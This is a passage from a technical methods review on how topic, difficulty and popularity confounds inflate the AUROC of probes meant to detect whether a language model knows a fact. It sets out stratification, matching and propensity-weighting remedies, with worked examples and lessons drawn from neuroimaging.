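Probes performed consistently until the correlation between the two properties reached 0.5, then began to get worse, as did most of the other methods. One type of autoencoder kept working until the correlation was perfect. Most methods failed to tell the properties apart at high correlations, although even a few examples in which one property occurs without the other are enough in principle.

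If the share of known items is r in one topic and 1 − r in another of equal size, the correlation between topic and knowledge is 2r − 1. The correlation is 0.5 when the shares are 75% and 25%, and 0.6 in the two-topic example. The experiment's four properties did not include knowledge, so 0.5 is not a safe limit for knowledge probes. Knowledge may well be harder to separate from topic than sentiment is, because sentiment is visible in the words of a sentence.

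Steering with a direction that mixes knowledge and topic would change both. If adding a "knowledge" direction makes a model answer more readily, it could be because the addition moved the model's hidden state towards a topic on which it usually answers. Balanced training data may not be enough to prevent this. When Mueller and colleagues trained autoencoders on data in which the properties were uncorrelated, each feature generally tracked a single property, but steering with it usually changed several. A direction that detects knowledge well can therefore still change other properties when used for steering.

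### The best layer and the best method

Researchers often pick the layer at which a probe has its highest pooled score and conclude that the model represents knowledge there. Topic imbalance can change which layer wins. Here are two imaginary layers in the two-topic example:

| Layer | Within topics | Between topics | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, mainly represents the topic | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
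| Later, represents knowledge regardless of topic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The pooled AUROC is higher at the earlier layer, although the later layer is much better at separating what the model knows from what it doesn't within a given topic. A plot of pooled AUROC by layer could therefore peak where the topic is easiest to detect, and a researcher might mistake that peak for the layer where the model retrieves facts.

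Topic imbalance can also change which method looks best. Seo and colleagues tested a confidence score, the average probability of the most likely first tokens after telling Llama to answer in one word. On familiar ParaRel topics, its AUROC was 0.692, compared with 0.888 for the probe. On new topics, it beat the probe, 0.731 to 0.703. Fitting the score means choosing only two numbers, so it can't learn which topics Llama is strong or weak on. Its advantage on new topics depended on the one-word instruction, though. Without that instruction, the confidence score's AUROC fell from 0.710 on familiar topics to 0.595 on new ones.

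Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, found similar reversals in models that process text, images, audio and video. Their four groups of questions differed in input type and answer format rather than topic, and accuracy ranged from roughly 40% in one group to over 80% in another. A measure of how much Gemini's sampled answers differed from one another had the highest pooled AUROC, 0.637, compared with 0.612 for a measure of how closely Gemini's reasoning matched the images and sounds. When AUROC was averaged over the four groups, the second measure scored higher, 0.610 against 0.602.

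Their results on individual features also changed. They combined five measures into one score, then removed each in turn to see which mattered most. The most important measure by pooled AUROC was the closest match between any reasoning step and the input. By the average over groups, removing that measure slightly improved the score, and a different measure mattered most. The differences are small, often about 0.01, so none of these rankings is very secure. But researchers regularly choose between methods on differences of that size, which is why Ghinassi and colleagues chose the average over groups as their main result.

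### Claims of a universal knowledge signal

Some researchers hope to find one signal that marks known facts on every subject. A high pooled AUROC on a varied dataset does not show that a probe has found one, because a score with no knowledge signal reached 0.80 in the two-topic example. A good within-topic AUROC can also mislead, because it is an average across topics. If ten topics contribute equally many pairs, an average of 0.70 could mean that the probe has an AUROC of 0.70 on each topic, or that it is perfect on four and at chance on the other six.

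Topics rarely contribute the same number of pairs. A topic with 500 known and 500 unknown items has 250,000 pairs, while one with 950 known and 50 unknown items has 47,500. The average therefore gives the least weight to topics that a model knows very well or very badly. To support a claim about every topic, a researcher would need to report each topic's AUROC separately, with its uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues took a step in this direction by ranking latents by their lowest score across four types of entity, so that a latent useful only for basketball players could not rank first.

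A signal found in many models could still be a topic effect. In the study of scholarly references, 37 of the 38 models did better on more common topics, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Models from different developers therefore tend to be strong and weak on the same topics. A score that only ranked topics by how much text exists about them would predict errors in nearly all of these models, even though it contained no information about any particular model.

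## Does the probe read the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty?

Different models tend to be strong and weak on the same topics and to miss the same questions within a topic. A probe that predicts one model's errors may therefore be estimating how hard a question is for models in general, without detecting whether this model has learned the fact.

A simple formula separates the two. Let p be the probability that model m answers question q correctly:

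log(p / (1 − p)) = a_m − d_q + k_mq

Here a_m is the model's overall ability and d_q is the question's difficulty, which is the same for every model. The last term, k_mq, is the model's advantage or disadvantage on this question beyond what a_m and d_q explain, and it averages zero across models. Suppose models of a certain size usually answer a question correctly 20% of the time, but one answers it correctly 90% of the time because its training text covered the subject well. The k_mq term accounts for this difference. A probe can predict many errors by estimating d_q alone, but it shows self-knowledge only if it detects something about k_mq.

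Difficulty in this sense is related to knowledge, since a question can be hard because few models have learned the fact. But a probe that detects only difficulty would give the same score to a model that has learned the fact and to one that hasn't.

### Human ratings are a poor substitute

Many datasets include difficulty ratings by people, but controlling for these ratings may not fully control for difficulty. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models on 8,640 four-option French quiz questions from a site that rates each question as beginner, confirmed or expert. The models' average accuracy was 60%, 52% and 48% on the three levels, where guessing would give 25%. If the levels are equally large, a score based only on the rating would predict whether a model with these averages answers correctly with an AUROC of 0.55. A probe could easily beat that and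 still detect only difficulty.

The researchers also gave five French speakers the questions from the models' six easiest and six hardest topics. On the hardest topics, people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to 25% at every level. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of topics, because models that are close to guessing on a topic overall can't do much better than guessing at any one level. With only five participants, the human accuracy figures are also rough estimates.

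The mismatch is clearer in individual questions. All 30 models knew the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India. Only four knew what is on the pin that a merchant gives Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. Guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so the models probably tended to pick the same wrong option.

Other kinds of question show a similar mismatch between human and model difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on word puzzles, using about 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' miss rates was only 0.28–0.42. In *AraLingBench* (2025), an Arabic test, models had a median accuracy of 58% on questions that people rated easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5%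 of the 43 Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026) that all three human judgements got wrong.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the answer to predict success in maths and coding, and found that the states encode a "model-specific" difficulty that differs from human judgements. But such a difficulty could still be common to all models. When *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to estimate how hard exam questions were for students, the models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' actual results. To show that a signal is specific to one model, a researcher has to compare it with other models.

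### Predicting one model's errors from another model's states

The comparison uses two probes trained to predict whether model A answered each question correctly. One takes A's hidden state as input, and the other, a cross-model probe, takes the hidden state of a different model, B, for the same question. If the cross-model probe predicts A's successes equally well, the accuracy of the probe on A's states is not evidence of privileged access, meaning access to information that only A has.

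B is a tougher comparison than the small text encoder that Seo and colleagues used, because B can represent an obscure name about as richly as A can. Equal scores still don't prove that A's states lack private information, because B might make up for what it lacks about A by representing the question better.

Ashuach and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the last without its supporting documents) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). At every fifth layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question, then averaged the AUROCs over the layers. In one version of the analysis, they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another possible source of hidden states.

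In that version, probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of roughly 0.74–0.80 on the full factual test sets. They beat the best cross-model probe by at most 0.021, and they lost or tied in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted its successes best on all three datasets. Its states were also usually the best predictors of the other models' successes, so Gemma may just represent questions better. In maths, the other models' states did as well as the model's own or slightly better.

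Much of what these probes detect seems to be familiarity with names and concepts. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the models' own states kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on the other two factual datasets.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained whole models to predict correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. From the question alone, Llama3-70B predicted whether its own answers would be correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model, which makes their similar scores weak evidence about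 what either one learned.

Their other main result is more informative. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on the answer records of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on a single model's record. With the same amount of training, the combined predictor did better for all eight models, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. If predicting success depended mainly on facts peculiar to each model, the other seven models' records should not have helped this much. However, the predictors were given the model's answer as well as the question, so part of what they learned was probably how to check answers, which would carry over between models even if each model had private information about what it knows.

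### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models' agreement on about 80% of factual questions was hiding a private signal. If model B usually succeeds where model A does, information in B's hidden state that predicts B's success also predicts A's success well. A cross-model probe could then match A's own probe by using B's private information in place of A's.

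They therefore tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Each pair of models had between 805 and 2,320 such questions per factual dataset. A model's own states now had an advantage in all nine factual combinations. All nine advantages were statistically significant in the main analysis, and seven were significant when the researchers included the larger model.

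They describe the advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of the distance between the cross-model probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, and the gains in AUROC were only 0.015–0.034. Dividing each gain by its share gives that distance, and hence both AUROCs. These are the results from the version with the larger model, approximate because they come from rounded figures:

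| Model | Dataset | Own states | Best other model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mintaka | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mintaka | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mintaka | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
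| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.015 |

The advantage is consistent, but the probes on the models' own states are close to chance. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the advantages to 0.030–0.081, but the highest AUROC for a model's own states is still only about 0.59, so a warning system based on such a probe would be nearly useless for these questions.

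The advantage of using a model's own states was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10–15, and then grew. The researchers think this reflects each model retrieving facts from its own memory as it processes the question. They found no advantage in maths. Other models' states did slightly better on MATH, by 0.004–0.011 on average. They also did better on GSM1K, although those comparisons rest on only 142–216 questions per pair.

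### When one model's labels are the inverse of the other's

If exactly one of two models is right on every question in a set, A's labels are the exact inverse of B's. For any score, then,

AUROC for A's labels = 1 − AUROC for B's labels

Any information about B's own success now counts against a cross-model probe that uses B's states to predict A. Take 100 questions on which the models agree 80% of the time:

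| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

Suppose B's hidden states show perfectly whether B will succeed, and the cross-model probe relies on this. On all 100 questions, it predicts A's successes with an AUROC of 0.80. On the 20 disagreements, it gives every question A got right a lower score than every question A got wrong, so its AUROC is 0. Now suppose A's states contain only the question's difficulty, and the disagreements are all equally difficult. A's own probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on them, which is 0.5 higher than the cross-model probe's, even though A's states contain no private information.

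Real signals are much weaker than this, but the same effect applies to them. Ashuach and colleagues knew that the labels were inverted, so they did not train probes on the disagreements, where a probe could have learned to reverse B's signal. They trained on the full set instead, but a probe trained this way learns to use B's signal in the direction that works for 80% of the questions, and that direction is wrong for every question in the test.

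The researchers consider a different objection, that questions near the boundary of what models know are harder to predict. They answer that this should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the cross-model probes lost more. The inverted labels are a reason to expect the cross-model probes to lose more.

It is hard to tell how much of the advantage this explains. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the model's own probe is almost exactly at chance, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the cross-model probe scoring below chance. In the other seven rows, the cross-model probe is at chance or above, but it might have scored higher without the inversion. The measured advantages therefore probably overestimate how much information A's states contain about A.

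These results are still informative. If B's states lower the cross-model probe's score because they contain a signal of B's own success, then B has model-specific information. Each of the three models took both roles and outperformed the others on its own labels, which would be hard to explain if none of their states contained anything model-specific. The maths result is also stronger than it looks, because the other models' probes did at least as well there despite the same disadvantage from the inversion.

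A fairer test would hold B's result fixed. Among the 50 questions that B got right in the example, A got 40 right and 10 wrong. A perfect detector of B's success gives all 50 the same score, so its AUROC for predicting A's success is 0.5, and B's private information neither helps nor hurts. The researcher could repeat the test on the 50 questions that B got wrong and average the two AUROCs. If A's own states still had an advantage, the inversion could not explain it.

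### Twenty models judge themselves

Another way to look for model-specific knowledge is to ask models what they can answer. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question, yes or no, before letting them try. One of the six test sets was SQuAD without its reading passages, which makes it a test of factual recall.

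On SQuAD, a single statistical factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models behaved roughly as if they all ranked the questions on the same difficulty scale and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A question's place on this scale correlated at 0.591 with its place on a similar scale built from the models' actual results. The correlation fell to 0.230 on contentious questions, which between 10% and 90% of the models got right and between 10% and 90% expected to get right. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the extremes of a scale usually lowers a correlation.

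Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. If model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better on that question. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in results and 0 if there is no relation. On SQuAD, τ averaged 0.037, and even this small relation vanished among pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. Difficulty alone can produce such a relation when one model is stronger than the other. Suppose that both models judge only how hard a question is, but the stronger one is more likely to predict success. On easy questions both predict success and succeed, and on very hard ones both predict failure and fail. On questions in between, the stronger model predicts success and succeeds while the weaker one predicts failure and fails. Their differences in confidence then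 match their differences in results, although neither model has assessed its own knowledge.

Maths was only an apparent exception. The average τ on MATH was 0.072 and did not vanish for models of similar accuracy, but the relation came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason step by step. The reasoning models often solved the problem before judging whether they could solve it. Confidence based on such an attempt is useful in practice, but it is not the kind of self-knowledge that a probe before the answer is meant to detect.

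The researchers also asked a few models for the same judgement 20 times each. On SQuAD, GPT-4o's share of yes answers predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.731, while the average judgement of all the models reached 0.751. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.622 and 0.750. The comparison somewhat favours the group average, because averaging over many models cancels their individual errors. The average could therefore predict better even if each model had some private information.

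These results concern what models state, and their hidden states may contain more. On three of the six test sets, a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in a model's reasoning predicted the model's successes better than the model's own repeated yes-or-no judgements did. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on stated confidence to choose between models, but only indirect evidence about probes.

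### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question holds difficulty fixed. When a dataset contains several sampled answers to each question, the pooled AUROC can be split into contributions from same-question and different-question pairs, just as it was split by topic. A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at it, so all same-question pairs are ties and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. A dataset with one attempt per question has no same-question pairs, so it can't be used to measure within-question AUROC.

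Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured both parts for five models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Their main score was the gap between the model's most likely next token and its twentieth most likely, averaged over the whole response. A large gap means that the model strongly favours one continuation. The average results were:

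| Pairs of one right and one wrong response | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same question | 0.583 |
| Different questions | 0.801 |
| All pairs | 0.799 |

The pooled figure, 0.799, is almost identical to the different-question figure because 99.05% of the pairs compare different questions. It therefore doesn't show that the score is barely better than chance at telling a right response from a wrong one to the same question. The first 1,000 tokens of a response were nearly enough to rank questions by how often the model got them right, while the weaker information about whether a particular response was correct was concentrated near its end.

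*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found an even larger gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC when it reconstructed a published claim that a reasoning model's success can be predicted from its hidden states within four tokens. It used public samples from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. A probe at the fourth token had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496 (95% interval 0.466–0.527). The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to the 512th token.

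He also showed how well a predictor can do without access to the attempt itself. He took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score depended only on whether that attempt was right. The score had an AUROC of 0.873, within the published range of 0.79–0.95 for probes of reasoning models.

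The hidden states did contain some information about single attempts. When Bulut trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, its within-problem AUROC rose to 0.556 at the 32nd token. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had begun to answer without reasoning.

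Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the question's difficulty as a confound but leaves others in place. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 same-question pairs, against 52% for a baseline that used token probabilities and question features. But in a second set of 237 pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one 78% of the time, and the probe's signal correlated with this timing.

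Comparing repeated attempts at a question also can't separate knowledge from difficulty in the basic experiment. The probe uses a hidden state from before the answer, which is the same for every attempt, so even a perfect detector of whether the model has the fact would have a within-question AUROC of 0.5. Bulut and Zhou's team use "difficulty" to mean one model's own success rate on a question, which combines d_q with k_mq. For a factual question, this rate is the recall strength of the fact. Their results show that a score depends on the question, not the attempt, but separating what the model knows from what makes the question hard for every model still requires a comparison between models.

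## How do stratification and matching remove these differences?

Besides comparing models, researchers can hold difficulty fixed by comparing only known and unknown items that are about equally difficult. The same approach works for topic, popularity or any other confound they can measure. In stratification, researchers compare known and unknown items within groups of similar questions, then combine the results. In matching, they keep only the items that have a similar counterpart with the opposite label.

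### A stratified comparison, step by step

A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the confounds from the claim. A claim that a probe detects knowledge of single facts requires holding topic, difficulty and popularity fixed. A claim that it predicts errors on similar questions requires none of this.
2. Measure each confound without using the probe or the hidden states it takes as input. The topic can come from the dataset, popularity from page views, and difficulty from the share of other models that answer correctly.
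3. Divide the test questions into strata, groups with the same or similar values on all the chosen confounds, before looking at any probe scores.
4. Compute the AUROC in each stratum that contains both known and unknown items, and report how many questions fall outside these strata.
5. Combine the AUROCs with weights chosen in advance, and give an interval for the result.

If stratum s has an AUROC of A_s and a weight of w_s, the combined figure is

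A = Σ w_s A_s / Σ w_s

The choice of weights can change the average a lot. Suppose the AUROC is 0.60 on a topic with 500 known and 500 unknown questions, and 0.80 on a topic with 950 known and 50 unknown. Weighting by the number of known-unknown pairs gives 0.63, while weighting by the number of questions gives 0.70. Both are legitimate averages, but a researcher who calculates both before choosing can pick the more flattering one.

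Small strata make the interval wide. For a score with no information about the label, the standard error of the AUROC in a stratum with k known and u unknown items is

√((k + u + 1) / (12ku))

If a score does not separate known from unknown items, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.03 in a stratum with 200 items of each kind, but 0.19 in one with five of each. An AUROC of 0.7 in the smaller stratum could therefore easily occur by chance.

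The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) asked four open models about 2,256 facts in up to three wordings each, which made many questions near copies of one another. To calculate intervals, it resampled whole subjects with replacement 300 times, recomputed each result every time, and reported the middle 95% of the values. A stratified analysis can resample subjects in the same way within each stratum.

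### Matching on topic

In the two-topic example, the model knows 800 of the 1,000 answers on the strong topic and 200 of the 1,000 on the weak one. To match on topic, the researcher keeps all 200 unknown items and a random 200 known items from the strong topic, and all 200 known items and a random 200 unknown items from the weak topic. A score based only on topic now ranks 40,000 of the between-topic pairs correctly and 40,000 incorrectly, so its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.5.

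Matching discards 1,200 of the 2,000 questions, but for a score with no information, it raises the standard error of the average within-topic AUROC only from 0.016 to 0.020. The increase is small because the smaller group in each topic limits the precision, and matching keeps all 200 items in that group.

Even after matching, a probe can give one topic higher scores than the other, which can lower its pooled AUROC, so the within-topic AUROC is the better measure. It also doesn't require discarding test questions, because topic can't affect a comparison between questions on the same topic. Matching is more useful for choosing training questions, or for analyses that are hard to stratify, such as a plot of average hidden states.

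Exact matching pairs items with identical values of a confound, and it can be much stricter than matching on topic. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses 800 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Each pair has an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same paragraph, so the passage's topic and style can't predict the label. The questions' wording still differs, and a text-only classifier could show whether it predicts the label. The labels also indicate whether the paragraph contains the answer, not whether a model has it in its parameters.

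Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, also matched the wording. They tested whether language models could detect, from a summary of an external memory, that the memory held an outdated record relevant to a question. They asked each of 148 questions about three versions of the memory: one with a valid record, one with an outdated record, and one with no relevant record. Because each question was paired with all three versions, a predictor that saw only the question would score exactly 0.50.

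They calculated a pooled AUROC and a matched AUROC, which is the share of questions for which the version with the outdated record scored higher than the version with the valid record. A simple predictor based on the names in the summary and one count of records had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 and a matched AUROC of 0.89. The pooled figure is probably lower partly because the counts also vary between questions for unrelated reasons. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the pooled one also includes the versions without the record.

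### Adding difficulty and popularity

Three bands of difficulty and three of popularity divide each topic into nine cells. Two topics then give 18 cells, with about 111 questions in each if the 2,000 questions are spread evenly. Twenty topics would give 180 cells, with only about 11 questions in each.

Even with enough questions, many cells will contain mostly known or mostly unknown items. These could be the known rates for the strong topic, which still average 80%:

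| | Obscure subject | Moderately known subject | Famous subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Medium question | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Hard question | 40% | 70% | 90% |

On average, the model would miss about one of the 111 easy questions about famous subjects. About a third of the time it would miss none (0.99¹¹¹ = 0.33), so the cell would have no pairs and would drop out of the analysis.

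Matching within all nine cells keeps about 356 of the topic's 1,000 questions, not many fewer than the 400 that remain after matching on topic alone. But it raises the share of hard questions from a third to half and cuts the share of questions about famous subjects from a third to 9%. A good result on the matched questions therefore applies mainly to hard questions and less famous subjects, and the probe might do better or worse on the questions people usually ask.

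Few subjects have exactly the same number of page views, so researchers have to match popularity in bands. Statisticians call this coarsened matching. Subjects in the same band can still differ considerably. Suppose a model's known rate rises steadily from 10% for the least popular subjects to 90% for the most popular. A score based only on popularity would have these AUROCs:

| Number of equal bands | Average AUROC within bands |
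|---|---|
| One (no stratification) | 0.77 |
| Three | 0.61 |
| Five | 0.57 |
| Ten | 0.53 |

With three popularity bands, a probe that detects only popularity could have an AUROC of 0.61. Narrower bands reduce this problem but create more empty cells. A researcher can check the choice of bands by computing the confound's AUROC within the strata, where it should be close to 0.5.

Rana chose his subjects from three bands. About a third had Wikipedia articles in 1 to 4 languages, a third in 5 to 19, and a third in 20 or more. This ensures enough obscure and famous subjects, but it doesn't make the known and unknown items equally popular. If a model knows more about famous subjects, those subjects will still be more common among the known items. The researcher has to compare known and unknown items within each band to remove that difference.

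Rana did make such a comparison in one analysis, but for the kind of answer, not popularity. He divided wrong answers into near misses, where the model later picked the right option in multiple choice, and gaps, where it didn't. For each possible answer, he averaged the hidden states of the questions to which the model gave that answer. He then ranked these averages by their distance from a new question's hidden state. The right answer's rank separated near misses from gaps with AUROCs of 0.75–0.82 in the four models.

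The rank depends partly on the number of possible answers. Eighth place is fairly good among 24 countries but poor among 10 sports. The share of near misses also varied between types of answer. Rana therefore repeated the test with only the country questions. The AUROCs were 0.74–0.84, so the mixture of answer types can't explain the result. Questions about famous and obscure subjects were still mixed, so popularity might explain some of it.

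### Propensity scores and weights

The propensity score reduces all the confounds to one number, the estimated chance that an item is known given its confounds c:

e(c) = P(known | c)

The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983. Here, it is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, given the question's topic, difficulty and popularity. A researcher can estimate it with a logistic regression that takes those three variables as inputs, then match or stratify questions by score. An easy question about an obscure subject in a topic the model is weak on could have the same score as a hard question about a famous subject in a topic it is strong on, so the researcher could compare them.

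This works even though the two questions have little in common. Among items with the same propensity score e, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | known, e) = P(known | c) × P(c | e) / P(known | e) = e × P(c | e) / e = P(c | e)

The same calculation for unknown items, with 1 − e in place of e, also gives P(c | e). Known and unknown items with the same propensity score therefore have the same mix of topics, difficulties and popularities. Among these items, a score that depends only on these confounds has an AUROC of 0.5. The balance will be imperfect if the regression estimates the propensity scores badly or if items in the same stratum have quite different propensity scores.

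A text-only classifier trained to predict the known/unknown label already estimates a propensity score from the question's wording, so the researcher can stratify by its predictions. If the classifier predicts the label almost perfectly, as one based on word counts did for SelfAware, few known and unknown items will have similar scores, and no adjustment method can make up for the missing comparisons.

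A researcher can also use the propensity score to reweight the items without discarding any. Each known item gets a weight of 1/e and each unknown one 1/(1 − e). If s_i is the score of known item i and s_j that of unknown item j, the weighted AUROC is

Σ v_i v_j [s_i > s_j] / Σ v_i v_j

where v is an item's weight, the sums run over all pairs of one known and one unknown item, and the bracket is 1 if the known item scores higher, a half for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the two-topic example, a known item weighs 1.25 on the strong topic and 5 on the weak one. The 800 known items on the strong topic then have a total weight of 1,000, as do the 200 on the weak one. The unknown items balance in the same way, and the topic-only score falls to 0.5.

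Unequal weights reduce precision. The 1,000 known items provide roughly as much information as 640 equally weighted ones, calculated as (Σv)²/Σv², which is more than the 400 left after matching. But in a cell where the model knows 99% of the answers, a single unknown item has a weight of 100, so one labelling mistake could change the result noticeably.

### Balancing the training set and the test set

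Balancing the training set keeps a probe from learning that questions on the strong topic are more often known. A probe that has learned this can't use it to score well on a balanced test set. Balancing only one of the two sets can give a misleading result.

In the two-topic example, balancing only the test set would make the knowledge signal look weaker than it is. The probe calculated earlier was trained on an unbalanced set, and changing the topic moved its score 15 times as far as changing whether the model knew the answer. On a balanced test set, ignoring random variation, it would correctly rank every pair of known and unknown items within a topic but only half of the pairs between topics, so its pooled AUROC would be 0.75. The same kind of probe trained on 200 known and 200 unknown items from each topic would learn only the knowledge direction and have an AUROC of 1.

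If the researcher balances only the training set, the probe may still give higher scores to questions on one topic, perhaps because of chance differences among the training questions. On an unbalanced test set, this would raise the probe's overall AUROC whenever the model also knows that topic better. A safer procedure is to separate training and test subjects first, balance the training questions, and report the within-topic AUROC on all the test questions.

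### Lessons from brain scans

In neuroscience, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, found that classifiers trained on brain scans could pick up confounds that the standard analysis of average brain activity removed. Discover magazine quoted them as saying that their concern applied only to claims that a brain region represents something, not to claims that its activity can predict behaviour.

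Woolgar, Golland and Bode attribute the problem to measures that ignore the direction of a difference, such as classification accuracy. Suppose half the participants react more slowly when following rule A and the other half when following rule B. The differences cancel in an average over all participants. But a classifier trained separately on each person can use reaction time to distinguish the rules, whichever one that person follows more slowly, and its accuracy will be above chance for everyone.

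Combining results from several language models can hide a topic imbalance within each one. If one model knows 80% of science answers and 20% of history answers, and another has the opposite rates, the topics look balanced across the two models. A topic-only score fitted separately to each model would still have an AUROC of 0.80 for both. The researcher therefore has to balance the questions separately for each model.

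Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two common methods on brain scans from 217 people. They trained classifiers to tell men from women and wanted to exclude the effect of brain size, which is larger in men on average and predicted sex by itself with an F1 score of about 0.8.

The first remedy was confound regression, the method that Kamiński and colleagues used to remove word counts from hidden states. It subtracts from each number x_j in the data the part that the confound C predicts:

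x_j(corrected) = x_j − Cβ_j

When Snoek and colleagues estimated β_j from the whole dataset, classification accuracy was often significantly below chance. In simulated data with no real signal, accuracy fell further as the confound became more closely related to the label. With 1,000 features and a confound identical to the label, the classifier got every item wrong.

This happens because the correction makes the two groups' averages equal over the whole dataset when the confound is identical to the label. If one group happens to be higher on some feature in the training data, it must therefore be lower on that feature in the test data. The classifier learns the difference from the training data and applies it in the wrong direction to the test data.

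Estimating β_j from the training data alone, then applying it to both the training and test data, removed this bias. Simulated data without a signal then gave results at chance. The journal version (2019) concludes that, of the methods tested, only this one appeared to control for confounds properly.

Todd and colleagues found that the apparent signal of which rule a person was following disappeared when they removed the effect of reaction time. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias from whole-dataset correction could explain this. Woolgar and colleagues, who accounted for reaction time when estimating brain activity, found a significant signal in many parts of the brain.

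*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses linear regression to correct for prompt length. It predicts each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the number of tokens in the prompt, subtracts the predictions, and trains the probe on what is left. It fits the regression only to training data, which is the safer approach. It also reports a predictor based on length alone. The correction removes only a linear relation between length and each number, so the probe might still use a nonlinear one.

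Even a regression fitted correctly can remove part of the knowledge signal. For topic, the regression amounts to subtracting each topic's average hidden state. In the two-topic example, where knowing the answer adds a vector d, the average for the strong topic contains 0.8d because the model knows 80% of its answers. The average for the weak topic contains 0.2d. After subtraction, the items are at these positions along d:

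| Topic | Known items | Unknown items |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Weak | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The gap within each topic is still 1, but the gap between a known item on the strong topic and an unknown item on the weak one is only 0.4, and such pairs make up 64% of all pairs. If each item also has normally distributed noise along d, with a standard deviation equal to the length of d, the within-topic AUROC is 0.76 but the pooled AUROC falls to 0.67. The researcher should therefore still compare items within topics after a confound regression.

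### When matching makes the task easier

Snoek and colleagues also tested a form of matching. They discarded scans until brain size was nearly unrelated to sex, which left 117 or 131 of the 217, depending on the type of scan. Classification then improved in many settings, even though losing this cue and having fewer scans should have made it harder.

They attribute the improvement to matching's tendency to discard the scans that were hardest to classify. In an extreme case from their simulations, matching raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. The classifier had been wrong about 75% of the discarded items and 20% of the retained ones. They conclude that discarding data is an unsuitable way to control for confounds.

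This objection is weaker for a within-topic comparison. If the researcher selects items at random within each topic and label, the remaining items are a random sample of the original ones, so the expected within-topic AUROC doesn't change. Matching is riskier if the researcher tries many subsets, or if it changes the mix of difficulty and popularity, as in the nine-cell example. Comparing the result with a stratified analysis of all the questions would help reveal such an effect.

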